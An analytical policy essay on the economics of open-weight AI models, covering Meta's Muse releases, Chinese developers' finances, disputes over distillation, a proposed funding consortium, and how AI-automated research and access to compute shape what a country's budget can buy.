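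In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert gives three reasons why Nvidia might stop releasing open models. Its Nemotron models could become good enough to annoy its largest customers, which sell closed models. Those customers could switch to their own chips, leaving Nvidia without the spare cash to fund open models. Or Nvidia could do so well that it decides to keep its best model, and the chips to run it, for itself. The second is the most likely in the next few years, since Google and Amazon already make their own chips.

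Companies that build products on open models, such as Cursor and Airbnb, have the simplest motive to fund them, because they want a cheap input. But they currently use mostly models that other companies have paid for.

Chinese developers release weights partly to win foreign customers, who may not want to send their data to a server in Beijing but are willing to run a Chinese model on an American cloud. A successful release also attracts investors. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026), a Chinese report on Moonshot's plans to list its shares, puts the company's value at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025, more than $20 billion in May and $35 billion after the release of Kimi K3 in July.

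State support may also be part of the explanation. Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy probably lies behind the rise of these developers, as it did with earlier industries, but says outsiders can't tell how much money or direction the state gives them. The state-owned operator China Mobile was among the investors that put more than $2 billion into Moonshot in May, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). This shows that Moonshot received some state money, but not that it received a subsidy, because China Mobile got shares in return.

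A government that helps a developer can also restrain it. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that Moonshot had to unwind its overseas holding company after Chinese regulators changed the rules. If Beijing decided that open weights were helping its rivals too much, Moonshot would have little choice but to stop publishing them.

### Meta's change of course

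Meta used to be the best-known sponsor of open models. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", but a year later he warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it released (Fortune, 2025). By then the company's position was weaker. Llama 4 had disappointed users, and Meta later admitted using special unreleased versions to get higher test scores, according to Fortune (2026).

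Meta then rebuilt its AI organisation. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. On April 8, 2026, Meta's new laboratory launched its first model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. Developers who had built on Llama could keep their copies but had no successor to move to. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised new open models in the Muse family, but he gave no date.

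The first of them came four months later, on August 10, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard one that lets anyone use the models commercially. Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg wrote that AI's biggest risk is control by a single entity. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check whether each release meets them.

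Meta did not release the larger model until October 15. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. At one byte per parameter, the model fits in the combined memory of two well-equipped Mac Studio computers. Its new licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use it for free.

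Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Meta noticed that running AI had become much more expensive and that many companies wanted control of their models. Meta also had little to lose, because its money comes mainly from advertising and it had few customers paying for a closed model. If Muse becomes a large business in its own right, releasing the weights will cost Meta more.

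Meta's record supports Alderson's main point. Meta stopped offering its best models to outside builders for six months and then resumed, both times for its own strategic reasons. Other sponsors may remain when one leaves, however, as builders could still use Qwen, GLM and Kimi during those months.

### The Chinese developers' finances

Two of the leading Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, are listed in Hong Kong and publish accounts. The table uses figures from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), converted at the company's own exchange rate, and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, most of which is compute.

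| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Gross profit | $37 million | $21 million |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Gross profit as a share of research spending | 12% | 7% |

Both companies spent more than two dollars on research for every dollar of revenue. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), a sceptical Chinese reading of Z.ai's results, notes that the company's gross profit grew by about 160 million yuan from a year earlier while its research spending grew by about 540 million. A company cannot keep spending this way without new money from investors.

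Since June, though, Z.ai's business has grown very quickly. Its managers said that August revenue, multiplied by twelve, came to $1.6 billion. That is about $133 million in one month, nearly as much as in the whole first half. If sales stayed at that level for six months and the gross margin stayed at 26%, gross profit would be about $210 million, enough to cover two-thirds of research spending at the first-half rate. LatePost puts MiniMax's annualised revenue at more than $800 million. At MiniMax's lower margin of 18%, gross profit would cover only about a quarter of its research spending.

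These calculations are rough, because GLM-5.3 was released in August, research budgets will rise, and LatePost warns that Chinese developers don't always explain what their annualised figures include. But the calculations weaken the idea that nobody can make money from a model that anyone may copy. Most of Z.ai's customers evidently prefer to rent the model, and its average price has about doubled since the start of the year.

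Z.ai also has plenty of cash. It raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) by selling new shares in July, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (李, 2026). That money would last about two years even if its losses tripled. Its share price fell roughly 60% from its June peak to the end of August, but was still ten times its January listing price.

Moonshot doesn't publish accounts yet. People familiar with the matter put its annual recurring revenue at $300 million in June, up from $200 million in April, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). It raised $3.5 billion in July, far more than it had first sought (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026)). After K3, it ran short of compute and for a time stopped taking new subscribers so that existing ones could use the model.

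LatePost, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek had revenue of only about 475 million yuan ($71 million) from January to July. Investors nevertheless valued the company at around $74 billion, about 600 times its annual revenue at that rate.

#### Charging the companies that host a model

Moonshot has found another way to earn money from open weights. By the end of August it was discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which want to offer Kimi to their cloud customers. Tencent's technology news service reported that Moonshot was asking for 30%. At that rate, Moonshot would receive $30 million from each $100 million of Kimi's output that a cloud company sold, without supplying any chips. Z.ai makes less than $25 million in gross profit on each $100 million of sales through its own service.

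Such fees could make large releases pay for themselves, but only if the licence stops cloud companies from hosting the model without paying. That restriction would make the model less open, and it would also apply to a start-up that sells access to its own adapted version. Builders may have to accept such restrictions if they want new models to keep being released.

Lambert predicted before these results that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai would all show signs of financial difficulty within a few years if they kept releasing their best models. It is too early to say he was wrong. Despite the losses, investors have given these companies enough money to continue for a while, so over the next two years a change of strategy or a government order seems more likely than bankruptcy to end these releases.

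### The dispute over distillation

If open developers get much of their models' ability by distilling closed ones, Anthropic and OpenAI are funding part of the open developers' research. In 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using fake accounts to extract Claude's abilities on a large scale. China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for IPO in Hong Kong* (2026) reports more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, although its summary mixes up the accusers and the accused. A White House official later made a similar accusation about Kimi K3.

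Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to turn a Qwen model into a reasoning model. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens. All the post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion, so the copied text could make up a large part of a model's post-training data. It would be about 0.5% of the pretraining data. At $15 per million tokens, the price Moonshot charges for K3's output, the 32 billion tokens would cost less than $500,000.

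The number of exchanges measures how much text somebody collected, but not how much it improved any model. Artzi notes that some people doubt the recent accusations because of the timing and because they question how well the technique works, while others have found supporting evidence. Timing matters for Claude Fable 5, which the public could use for only about three weeks in total before Moonshot launched K3. That is very little time to collect answers and train on them. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer.

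Z.ai isn't among the three companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude on a large scale, yet its GLM-5.2 was at least as good as most of their models. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3, after an extra month of post-training, improved on GLM-5.2's completion rate by more than half on the company's own coding test. Either a developer can reach this level without copying Claude on such a scale, or Z.ai copied it and Anthropic did not notice.

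A university could measure the effect without breaking anyone's terms of use. It could train two copies of a weaker open model, one on 16 million answers from Kimi K3 and the other on ordinary public data, then compare them on private tests. If the first copy closed most of the gap with K3, Anthropic's complaint would look much more serious. If it improved on short questions but not on long tasks, the doubters would have the better case.

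#### If closed developers block it

Distillation is hard to block. The accounts in Anthropic's case averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer can reach in a few weeks, so the company has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike. The technology site remio reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation attempts in April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have also lobbied the US government for help, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

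If they succeeded, open developers would have to produce more of their own examples and build more training environments. Well-funded companies such as Moonshot could do this, though their models might take longer to catch up. Small developers would suffer more, unless they could distil an open model instead. But Alderson points out that distillation needs a strong base model, and for most small developers that base model is itself an open-weight release.

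Legal restrictions would also affect developers unevenly. An American company that breaks a rule against distillation can expect a lawsuit, while a Chinese one may be beyond the reach of US courts. The National CIO Review's *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight AI Push* reports that Zuckerberg has called for changes to US policy on distillation and training data for this reason. He is right that such a rule could hold back Meta more than Moonshot, but Meta also has an interest in learning cheaply from its competitors.

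If copying is unrestricted and a competitor can reproduce a new ability for half a million dollars soon after its release, closed companies have less reason to spend hundreds of millions developing it. Progress would then slow for closed models and for the open models that depend heavily on distillation.

### Lambert's consortium

Lambert expects companies that use open models to form a consortium to pay for them. The idea came to him while he was talking with Percy Liang, who leads Marin. Lambert expects more companies to rely on open models while fewer are willing to give strong ones away. He thinks many would pay a tenth of the cost of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if enough others joined. In return, they might influence the model's size and get early access to it.

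A tenth of a $1 billion programme is $100 million, and a fiftieth is $20 million. Netflix or a large bank could afford $20 million a year if it saved more than that on closed models. But even $20 million is 57 times the highest membership fee at the Agentic AI Foundation.

Free riding is the obvious difficulty. If the consortium publishes its weights, a company that pays nothing gets the same model. Suppose the programme costs C, n members share the bill equally, and early access and influence are worth e to each member. A company that expects the release to happen anyway will pay only if

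e > C/n, or n > C/e

If e is $25 million and the programme costs $1 billion, the consortium needs more than 40 members. With 50, each pays $20 million for privileges worth $25 million. If 15 of them leave, the rest owe almost $29 million each, which is more than their privileges are worth, so more members will leave. This can happen even if the model is worth $60 million to each of the original 50, three times the programme's cost in total.

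The consortium could make membership more valuable by giving members the weights six months early. If that raised e to $50 million, just over 20 members would be enough. But everyone else would get the weights six months later, so the consortium would gain stability by being less open.

Sharing control is also difficult, because a phone maker wants a small model that runs on a battery, while a cloud company wants the largest one its servers can hold. Lambert admits his first instinct is that such a project will fail. One reader of his essay predicted that members would treat the shared model as a starting point and keep their best improvements private.

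Sematech, a chip industry consortium, is a mixed precedent for an AI consortium. Fourteen American companies formed it in 1987 to improve chip manufacturing, and for years the US government paid about half of its roughly $200 million annual budget. The members were reluctant to share their best production methods, so Sematech turned to helping their equipment suppliers. An AI consortium might likewise do better building data sets, training environments and a medium-sized base model than trying to build the best model in the world.

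Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition is the closest thing so far to a consortium that funds open models, but Lambert describes it as one rich company's attempt to get the idea started. Ball says sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds could also contribute. He doubts that a single global consortium would be good for the world, though he thinks distrust of the US government makes one more likely.

Even without a consortium, Lambert expects many companies to go on releasing smaller open models, which are cheap to make and useful for specialised work, but he expects fewer to release models near the frontier. People who adapt models would then be reasonably well supplied, but a company like Cursor, which needs a very strong model to start from, could be in trouble.

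### What to watch through 2028

Several events should show whether Alderson or the optimists are closer to the truth.

| Event | Evidence that open weights will last | Evidence that they are a gift that can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's stock-market listing, planned for early 2027 | It still publishes weights within weeks of each launch | It delays them, or gives them only to companies that pay |
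| Z.ai's and MiniMax's results for 2027 | Gross profit covers most research spending | Losses grow and they keep their best models closed |
| Meta's next large Muse model | Weights follow promptly under similar terms | Meta releases only small models |
| Effective limits on distillation | The lag stays near its present four months | The lag grows to a year or more |
| A fall in Nvidia's chip sales | Nvidia keeps funding large Nemotron models | It cuts them back |
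| A serious attempt at a consortium | Dozens of companies commit money for several years | Members join for early access, then leave |

Moonshot's stock market listing will probably soon provide particularly useful evidence about who pays for open models. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) puts the listing in the first quarter of 2027. The prospectus should give audited figures for Moonshot's research spending and its income from other companies that host its models. After the listing, shareholders will be able to question its decision to give away its most valuable product.

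An open developer might also take the lead. Publishing weights is easiest for a company that is behind, because the release attracts attention and gives away little when customers can already buy better models elsewhere. If Moonshot or Meta trained the world's most capable model and still released its weights within weeks, that would be strong evidence that open weights can last.

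## Where the four approaches support or weaken one another

Building advanced AI takes chips, methods, people and usually an existing model to start from, and none of the four approaches supplies them all. How much a government gains from its spending therefore depends a good deal on what others already give away.

### Public compute and open science

A group with a large grant of GPU-hours but no training recipe will use up most of the grant finding out what works, and even an excellent recipe is no use without chips to train on. BigScience, the project that made BLOOM, had both. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites it as a case of an openly licensed model that researchers trained on a publicly granted supercomputer.

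Garrido-Merchán builds on Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities look after shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that such arrangements tend to last when the rules on taking match the rules on contributing. Public compute could work in the same way. In return for an hour on a chip, which nobody else can then use, the user can publish a recipe that any number of people can use.

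Based on the Olmo 3 figures, a published recipe that lets the next group skip half of the experiments would save 3.4 million GPU-hours. Ten such groups would together save 34 million, about four times what the whole Olmo 3 programme used. If the first group keeps its results secret, the public may pay for the same experiments ten more times.

### Free weights and public spending

Free weights make publicly funded pretraining harder to justify. The larger Apertus model took 6 million GPU-hours to train, which would cost €12 million at €2 an hour. A finance minister could reasonably ask why the country should spend that when Kimi K3 is free to download and much stronger. The same GPU-hours would keep 28 copies of K3 running for a year.

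But running a copy of K3 takes 24 H100s, which few schools, town halls or small firms can afford, so every strong free model adds to the demand for a public service that runs it. The EU has already planned for this by reserving much of the public computing time at its gigafactories for finished models and services. There are still reasons for public pretraining, such as neglected languages and the risk that companies stop releasing weights, but they justify keeping one or two good teams rather than having every country train its own general chatbot.

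Free weights give open science researchers strong models to work with, but they also draw users away from fully open models. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that projects like Ai2's usually get less visibility and use than large corporate models, despite their technical contributions. Projects with few users find it harder to attract funding, and companies have little commercial reason to publish their data if people download their models anyway. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) adds that more developers now make people ask for access before downloading.

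### What shared software does for the other three

Downloaded weights are useless without a program that can run them on the user's chips. One of the most widely used is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA on an ordinary computer. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) analysed 7,681 changes that the project accepted over three years. By March 2026, llama.cpp worked with 17 kinds of hardware and 104 families of models.

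Open weights depend on shared software, but the companies that released the models did little of the work to support them in it. Among the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the typical owner contributed nothing to the support for its own model. The core team and people of unknown affiliation did nearly two-thirds of the work.

Lee and colleagues also found that llama.cpp's code for Nvidia's CUDA had received about 800 changes, nearly twice as many as its code for Apple's chips. Nvidia's engineers made a minority of the CUDA changes. The most active contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, working in a personal capacity. People improve the software for the chips they have, and the chip maker benefits without paying them.

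The same thing can happen on a much larger scale when a government buys chips. Suppose a country spends €500 million on a machine with one maker's chips, and 500 research groups each write software that would cost €100,000 to move. When the machine needs replacing, a competing chip maker will have to charge €50 million, or 10%, less to make up for the cost of moving. Public money will have strengthened a supplier that the country wanted to depend on less. EuroHPC has avoided the worst of this by buying AMD chips for both LUMI and its successor. A government could also require users to publish code that runs on two makes of chip, and pay for the extra work.

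Common tools help open science too, because other people can rerun published code without rebuilding everything it depends on. The tools may also steer research. Smith and colleagues point out that whoever controls a platform like PyTorch can shape which designs and tests researchers use by default. An idea that runs slowly on the standard tools may never be properly tested.

Open agent protocols can help or hurt closed models. A company that has connected 30 tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol can replace Claude with an open model such as K3 and keep the connections. But those connections also make Claude more useful and may be why the company bought it. If a closed developer has 100 customers, gains 50 because of the protocol and then loses a fifth of the 150 to open models, it ends up with 120 customers and the open models gain 30, so both benefit from the protocol.

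Some evidence suggests that customers do switch models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the balance between open and closed models in one marketplace shifts with their relative prices and capabilities. People who buy through a marketplace probably switch more readily than most other customers, so a protocol may have less effect on a bank that has spent a year testing one model.

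### Profits in the closed layers

David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker objected more generally in 2024 that if a few companies own the other layers of an AI product, they collect much of the benefit when one layer becomes free. The layers include chips, development software, data, a model and a way to reach customers. When one becomes free, demand for the others rises, and outsiders improve the free layer for the companies that own the rest. As Lee and colleagues summarise the argument, even the most open model doesn't let people take part meaningfully while a few firms control the compute needed to train and run it. Smith and colleagues, who include Widder, add that companies can use selective openness to strengthen their own technical standards and steer innovation without giving up control.

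In a hypothetical case, the developer of a closed model charges €10 for a job, spends €4 of it on chips and keeps €6. An equally good free model is then released, and a hosting company uses it to do the job for €5, of which €4 still goes to the owners of the chips. Customers order three times as many jobs, so the chip owners take in €12 for every €4 they took in before. Customers also gain, since they pay half as much per job. If chips are scarce, however, the chip owners can raise their share from €4 to €7. The job then costs €8, and the chip owners have taken €3 of the €5 that customers were saving on each job.

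So the argument depends on how easily the supply of the closed layer can grow. The evidence since 2024 mostly fits this argument. The five largest owners of AI chips have increased their share of the world's total, and chips have become more expensive to rent. But Epoch AI thinks prices most likely rose because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, so the chip owners would probably have done very well even without open weights.

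llama.cpp provides more direct evidence. Vulkan is an open standard for running programs on any maker's graphics chips. Nvidia contributed almost nothing to llama.cpp's Vulkan support before late 2024, but by 2026 it was making about half of the changes. One of them used a feature that exists only on Nvidia's chips, and another leading contributor immediately asked whether a version for all makers' chips could follow. Vulkan may end up working best on chips from Nvidia, which already dominates the closed alternative.

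In February 2026, Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face, which already hosted most of the models that people run with llama.cpp. Lee and colleagues worry that one company now influences where people find models, how they convert them and which program they load them with. But the code keeps its permissive licence, so others can copy it and continue the work. Hugging Face also reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to avoid having a single dominant investor. This looks to me more like the developers of a useful project finding an employer than like enclosure, but users would have a harder time if Hugging Face's interests changed.

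Other developments since 2024 fit poorly with the argument that openness simply serves the dominant American companies. Chinese developers and unaffiliated individuals have taken over much of the open layer, which the American companies should have kept control of if the argument were right. Kaffee and Longpre think a single repackaged version of a model can now affect what people use as much as a major new model does. Moonshot has also asked the largest cloud companies, which own the closed layer, for a share of what they earn from its open model, Kimi.

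*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) treats openness as a market strategy that companies will keep using, which seems more accurate than calling it charity or a trick. Widder, West and Whittaker seem right about training from scratch and advancing the frontier, which still depend on chips that a few companies own. They were too pessimistic about adapting and building on existing models. Cursor rents its chips from those same few companies, but it could not have made Composer 2 without free weights.

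Cloud companies could settle part of the dispute by publishing how much of their AI revenue comes from open-weight models and their margin on it. If the margin were higher than on ordinary computing, they would be capturing much of the benefit of openness.

### Who gains most from published methods

Open science may have a similar problem, because a better method could be worth more to people who have more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with the transformer and with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better level.

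The reason is that the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the error falls in proportion to C^(−α) with the old method and C^(−β) with the new one, where C is the compute used. The new method then matches the old one with less compute, by a factor of

k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If β equals α, everyone saves the same proportion. If β is larger, the saving grows with C.

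Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements since the LSTM cut the compute needed about 20-fold for a developer using 10¹⁶ operations, and 3,360-fold for one using 1.3 × 10²². Within that range, a developer with a thousand times as much compute as another would get a saving about 12 times as large.

These figures involve a lot of extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the smallest Olmicro. The study covers methods up to 2023, so it leaves out recent work on reinforcement learning, and it includes no experiments on the choice of data. Nearly all the growth comes from two changes, the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its data. Most of the smaller improvements helped everyone about equally.

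In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with the compute used to train them. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Methods that spread across the field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. Among major developers, the smallest amount of compute used to reach one modest score fell 50-fold because of both shared and secret methods.

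The two studies can be reconciled, because better methods can widen the gap between a small developer and the frontier while making it much cheaper for that developer to reach any fixed level of capability. Switzerland, for example, can train a useful translation model for less money each year and still fall further behind OpenAI.

Mertens and colleagues may overstate how much some developers owe to good methods, because they count only the compute used to train the model itself. A small model that learned from a larger one's answers therefore looks very efficient. They also found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a single company's models, so a published recipe may be worth much less or much more than the average suggests.

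How well open science spreads capacity also depends on who publishes. When Google published the transformer, it already had the method, so publication could only help others catch up. When a university publishes a new method, the largest companies can use it the same week, and if the method's savings grow with the compute used, they gain the most. Open science therefore spreads capacity best when the leaders publish, but they now publish the least. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that secret methods could slow smaller developers considerably, but argues that these developers should still catch up in the long run as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether.

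### When AI does the research

The comparison so far has assumed that people do the research, but AI is doing more of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

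The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is unfortunate for readers, but it suggests Anthropic thinks other developers could learn a lot from how it uses AI in research.

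Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour has to increase for AI progress to double in speed. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Developing new methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments don't speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the figure today is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and her estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

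If builders can download a good research agent, they no longer need to hire hundreds of scarce researchers. But they need chips to run the agent and test its ideas, so their capacity comes to depend on how many agents and experiments they can run at once.

### A thousand chips against a million

Consider one laboratory with 1,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Ai2 used for Olmo 3, and another with a million, slightly fewer than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Give the small one 50 researchers and the large one 2,000. On Cotra's assumption, the amount of research is

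√(labour × chips for experiments)

Suppose both now download the same agent, which is as demanding to run as Kimi K3, and each uses half its chips to run it. Suppose also that every 24 chips run 50 copies at once, and that each copy does as much work as one researcher.

| | 1,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 50 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Research with people only | 224 | 44,700 | 200 |
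| Agents | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Chips left for experiments | 500 | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Research with people and agents | 725 | 708,000 | 977 |

The small laboratory does three times as much research as before, and the large one does 16 times as much. The large one gains more because it had 500 chips per researcher, compared with 20 at the small one, so a shortage of people was holding it back more. If an agent is worth only a tenth of a researcher, the small laboratory does about 20% more research than before, and the large one does about five times as much.

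A thousand times as much research doesn't produce progress a thousand times as fast, because agents repeat one another's work and the easy ideas run out. If every tenfold increase in research only doubles the pace, the large laboratory used to progress about five times as fast as the small one and now progresses about eight times as fast. That change is smaller than the table suggests, but it still favours the large laboratory.

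The result could be worse for the small laboratory. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how far labour can replace compute in AI research, and gets opposite answers from two models. Labour substitutes for compute quite well in the baseline model, but is almost useless without more compute in the other, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments. Suppose each researcher needs 100 chips for experiments. The small laboratory has enough chips for only ten of its 50 researchers, so extra agents do nothing for it. The large one has enough for 10,000 researchers but employs 2,000, so agents could increase its research up to fivefold.

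More reasoning can make up for some missing experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.0 research tasks and found that the model made better use of its experimental compute when it spent more tokens on reasoning. A small laboratory can therefore use more reasoning to get by with fewer experiments, but a large one can buy more reasoning too.

The table also leaves out the lag between the large laboratory's own models and the best downloadable agent. If that agent stays four months behind while progress doubles in speed, the gap in ability doubles. Outsiders also run their agents on far less computing power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the difference at "like 10,000x", though this is an offhand remark rather than a measurement.

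Whether the large laboratory's lead then becomes permanent depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress would keep accelerating without extra chips or people if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index made research at least 15% more productive. In September, before METR's assessment, their rough estimate of this productivity gain was 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising. They also describe a slower loop in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips. A company that gives its weights away benefits less from this loop than one that sells its model.

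Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute any laboratory uses to run AI for its own research. If the large companies published each year what share of their compute goes to this and what share goes to experiments, outsiders could see which of the two models is more accurate.

Automated research makes public compute more valuable, because chips become the scarcest input. It also strengthens the case for publishing results, including failures. A thousand small laboratories running the same agent are likely to have many of the same ideas, and published results let them avoid repeating experiments and use their chips for new ones.

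### What €1 billion buys

A medium-sized country with €1 billion to spend over five years could buy its own chips, pay for part of a shared open model, or hire people to work on methods, data and standards. The prices below are assumptions and use an exchange rate of one dollar per euro.

| | Own chips | A fifth of a joint model | People, data and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €35,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building, power and operators | €5 billion in all, 70% of it for compute at €2 an hour | €200,000 a year per person, and compute at €2 an hour |
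| What it buys | 28,600 H100-equivalents for five years | One large open-weight model and a fifth of the influence over it | 500 researchers, 100 software engineers, €200 million of data and 100 million GPU-hours |
| Level it mainly serves | Two to four, for groups that already have the skills | One to three, for everyone | Four, and better work at two and three |

#### Its own chips

The machine would be slightly larger than JUPITER. If it were always busy, an hour on it would cost €0.80, well below the €2 rental price. If it stood idle half the time, an hour of use would cost €1.60 and the price advantage would mostly disappear.

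In one year the machine would supply 250 million GPU-hours, enough for about 40 training runs like the larger Apertus model's or 5,000 full Fast Lane grants. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take the whole machine three and a half years, so the machine wouldn't bring the country to level five. It wouldn't bring the country to level four either unless the country already has people who can train a model, because this budget leaves no money for them.

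#### A joint model

Five countries paying €1 billion each would have €3.5 billion for compute. If 15% of that went on the final training run, the run would use about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 29 times as many as DeepSeek V4-Pro took and about 30% of the number GPT-6 Astra took. If the partners bought chips and kept them in use for five years, they would get 2.5 times as much compute for the money, but much of it would come too late to train the model.

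With a good team, this could produce one of the strongest open-weight models in the world, though frontier models would have advanced by the time it came out. Everyone could use it, adapt it and build on it, including countries that paid nothing. The €1 billion would also buy this country a say in the model's languages and licence, and perhaps a fifth of the places on the team. The people in those places would learn to work at level four, and they may be worth more to the country than its share of the model.

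#### People, data and standards

Half of the money here pays for researchers, and the rest goes to data (€200 million), rented compute (€200 million) and engineers who make the software run on several kinds of chip (€100 million). The compute is essential because researchers without chips would soon leave. A hundred million GPU-hours would cover 12 programmes the size of Olmo 3's, including experiments.

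This is the most reliable way for a country without an experienced team to reach level four. Olmo 3.1's lead over the larger Apertus shows how much compute a skilled team can save. But unlike machines or published models, the people can leave, and OpenAI can easily pay them several times €200,000.

Under the square-root rule, the country would get the most research by dividing its money equally between people and compute. Spending €350 million on each would produce about 11% more research than spending €500 million on one and €200 million on the other. The exact split therefore matters much less than having a reasonable amount of both.

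#### How soon agents can do the work

Downloadable research agents could reverse the ranking. On the assumptions used above, half of the country's own machine could run about 30,000 of them. If each were worth only a tenth of a researcher, they would do the work of 3,000 people, six times as many as the third option employs. A country should therefore put more of its money into chips if it expects such agents by 2028, and hire researchers first if it doubts they will arrive by then.

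An undecided country could hire 200 researchers now, rent the compute they need, and decide in 2028 how to spend most of the money. Waiting could be expensive if rental prices keep rising as they did in 2026. But by 2028 the country would have researchers who could advise on what kind of machine to buy, and it could test how much useful research the best downloadable agent does for them.
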